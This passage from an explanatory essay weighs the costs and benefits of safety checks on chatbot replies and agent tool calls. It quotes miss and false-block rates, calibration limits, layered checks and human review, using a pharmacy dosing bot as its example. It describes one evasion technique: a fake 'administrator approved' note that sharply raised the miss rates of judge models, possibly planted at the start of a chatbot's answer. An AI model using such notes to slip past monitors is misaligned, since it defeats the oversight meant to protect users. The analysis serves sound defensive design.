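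They argue this part of their case without measurements. Ray's tests of AI agents provide some, although the checks there blocked tool calls rather than chat replies. Attackers succeeded four times in 949 runs with a check and 45 times in 949 runs without one. But the check blocked 78 per cent of all tool calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25.4 to 18.0 per cent.

In the 560 runs that involved workspace tasks, the check brought no security benefit, because no attack succeeded even without it. It still blocked 85 per cent of calls and reduced the share of tasks completed from 26.4 to 16.3 per cent. In a separate set of paired runs, the check prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only when it was on, because blocking one action had changed what the agent did next.

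Customer complaints are a poor measure of this harm because a customer who sees a fallback reply doesn't know what the original contained. The pharmacy should have a pharmacist read a sample of withheld replies and record which ones would have helped, including any that someone needed urgently.

### One million replies

When violations are rare, even a check with respectable error rates can block far more acceptable replies than violations. Ray tested Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, on a curated set of actions. It missed 15 per cent of violations and wrongly blocked 9 per cent of acceptable actions. If a check with those error rates screened a million chatbot replies, of which 100 broke its rule, it would miss about 15 violations and wrongly block about 90,000 acceptable replies.

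| | Violations | Acceptable replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 85 | 89,991 | 90,076 |
| Passed | 15 | 909,909 | 909,924 |

Readers get 15 bad replies instead of 100, but nearly 90,000 people get a fallback in place of an acceptable reply. Only one blocked reply in about 1,060 is a violation. The false-block rate would have to fall from 9 per cent to 0.0085 per cent for wrongful blocks not to outnumber correct ones.

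These rates may not carry over to live traffic. The curated set had only 60 items, so each rate depends on a handful of them, and the items were tool calls. On 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a collection of tests for AI agents, the same classifier missed 46 per cent of violations and wrongly blocked 10 per cent of acceptable instructions. Ray attributes this to the classifier's training on harmful content, which only partly suits it to finding misuse of tools. The false-block rate on live traffic could also be lower than 9 per cent, since most replies about opening hours look nothing like a violation.

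Attackers will push the miss rate up. Ray gave 11 language models 35 violations to judge, each with the same short note claiming that an administrator had approved it. The note raised the miss rate of eight models by 20 to 60 percentage points. An attacker could try the same trick on an output check by asking the chatbot to begin its answer with such a note.

Newer systems don't clearly avoid the trade-off. In a test of 400 prompts, Zhou and colleagues' input and output checks together missed 12 per cent of harmful cases and blocked 10.5 per cent of harmless ones. At those rates, a million replies would include 12 missed violations and about 105,000 wrongful blocks. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, running on the same language model, blocked none of the harmless prompts but missed 48 per cent of the harmful ones.

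If a check returns a score, the operator can lower the threshold for blocking and miss fewer violations. When Ray set the threshold for one judge, Google's Gemma 2, to keep misses below 10 per cent, it wrongly blocked 78 per cent of acceptable instructions. Setting a threshold responsibly also takes known violations to calibrate it on. With n of them and a target miss rate of δ, Ray's method works only if:

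*(n + 1) × δ ≥ 1*

A target of 5 per cent therefore needs at least 19 known violations, and a target of 0.1 per cent needs 999. With fewer, the method blocks everything, as it did for all 23 judges in Ray's test at the 5 per cent target. An operator whose model breaks the rule 100 times in a million replies would have to search about ten million replies to collect 999 violations.

### Adding checks or narrowing the task

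A second check helps if it misses different violations from the first. Suppose two checks each have a 15 per cent miss rate and a 9 per cent false-block rate, and the gate blocks a reply if either check rejects it. If their errors are independent, both miss 2.25 per cent of violations, so about two of the 100 get through, while wrongful blocks rise to about 172,000. If both checks miss the same violations, 15 still get through.

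Language models may well share blind spots. Ray found that judges from seven vendors agreed with one another more than with the labels in the AgentDojo test. The labels may not have suited the task, but Ray couldn't rule out shared errors among the models. A second harm classifier would probably pass the 75 ml reply, as the first did, because polite advice from a named leaflet doesn't look harmful. The dose calculator is a much better second layer because it works differently.

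A model that produces fewer violations also leaves less for the check to catch. In the tutor experiment, an older model, Gemini 2.5, with a carefully written prompt and no gate, received 19 majority flags and scored 1.897 for helpfulness. Gemini 3.5 with both checks received 14 flags and scored 1.383. The two setups differ in model as well as prompt, and the same unreliable panel judged the replies. The results still suggest that an operator should try to improve the model's replies before accepting a gate that replaces most of them.

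The pharmacy can also narrow the task until a program can check whether the text follows the rule. A form could ask for the child's weight, with the unit printed beside the box, and ordinary code could calculate the dose from the product record. The model would then only explain how to use the syringe, and a program could easily enforce an exact ban on numbers in its text. Parents could no longer ask about doses in their own words, but that seems a minor loss when one missing character in the calculation can injure a child.

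Approved answers restrict the model further. It only chooses from texts that pharmacists have written, so readers never see the model's own wording. This puts into practice a construction that Amer and colleagues use, a check that passes only a finite list of permitted texts. The tutor experiment included similar replies, which ordinary code generated and which never gave more than a hint. These replies drew no majority flags, and their helpfulness score of 1.370 was almost the same as the gated model's.

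The risk is then that the model chooses the wrong approved answer. Pharmacists can review 400 approved answers, but they can't review every question that might lead to each one. If the model answers the mother with the approved text for adults, the child gets too large a dose even though every word of the text is correct. Each approved answer therefore needs conditions that the application can test, such as limits on the patient's age and weight, and the gate should withhold the answer when a condition fails or a fact is missing.

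Human review can handle cases that no rule describes, but it doesn't scale to a busy chatbot. Reading the 90,076 blocked replies in the earlier example would take about 1,500 hours at a minute each. Reviewers could release the good replies among them, but they wouldn't find the 15 violations, which are among the 909,924 replies that passed. A random sample of 1,000 of those would have a 1.6 per cent chance of including a violation.

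Review before release is realistic when the volume is small and the stakes are high. If 200 parents a day ask about doses, a pharmacist could approve each reply, though parents would have to wait and would need another source of help at night. Amer and colleagues point out that an overseer needs enough information, time and authority to question the system. Here the pharmacist needs the child's weight and the product's strength on the same screen as the reply, time to do the calculation, and the authority to stop the message. A pharmacist who approves hundreds of correct doses in a row may stop doing the calculation. The pharmacy can test for this by adding invented cases with known errors, such as 75 ml for a 12 kg child, and counting how many the pharmacist catches.
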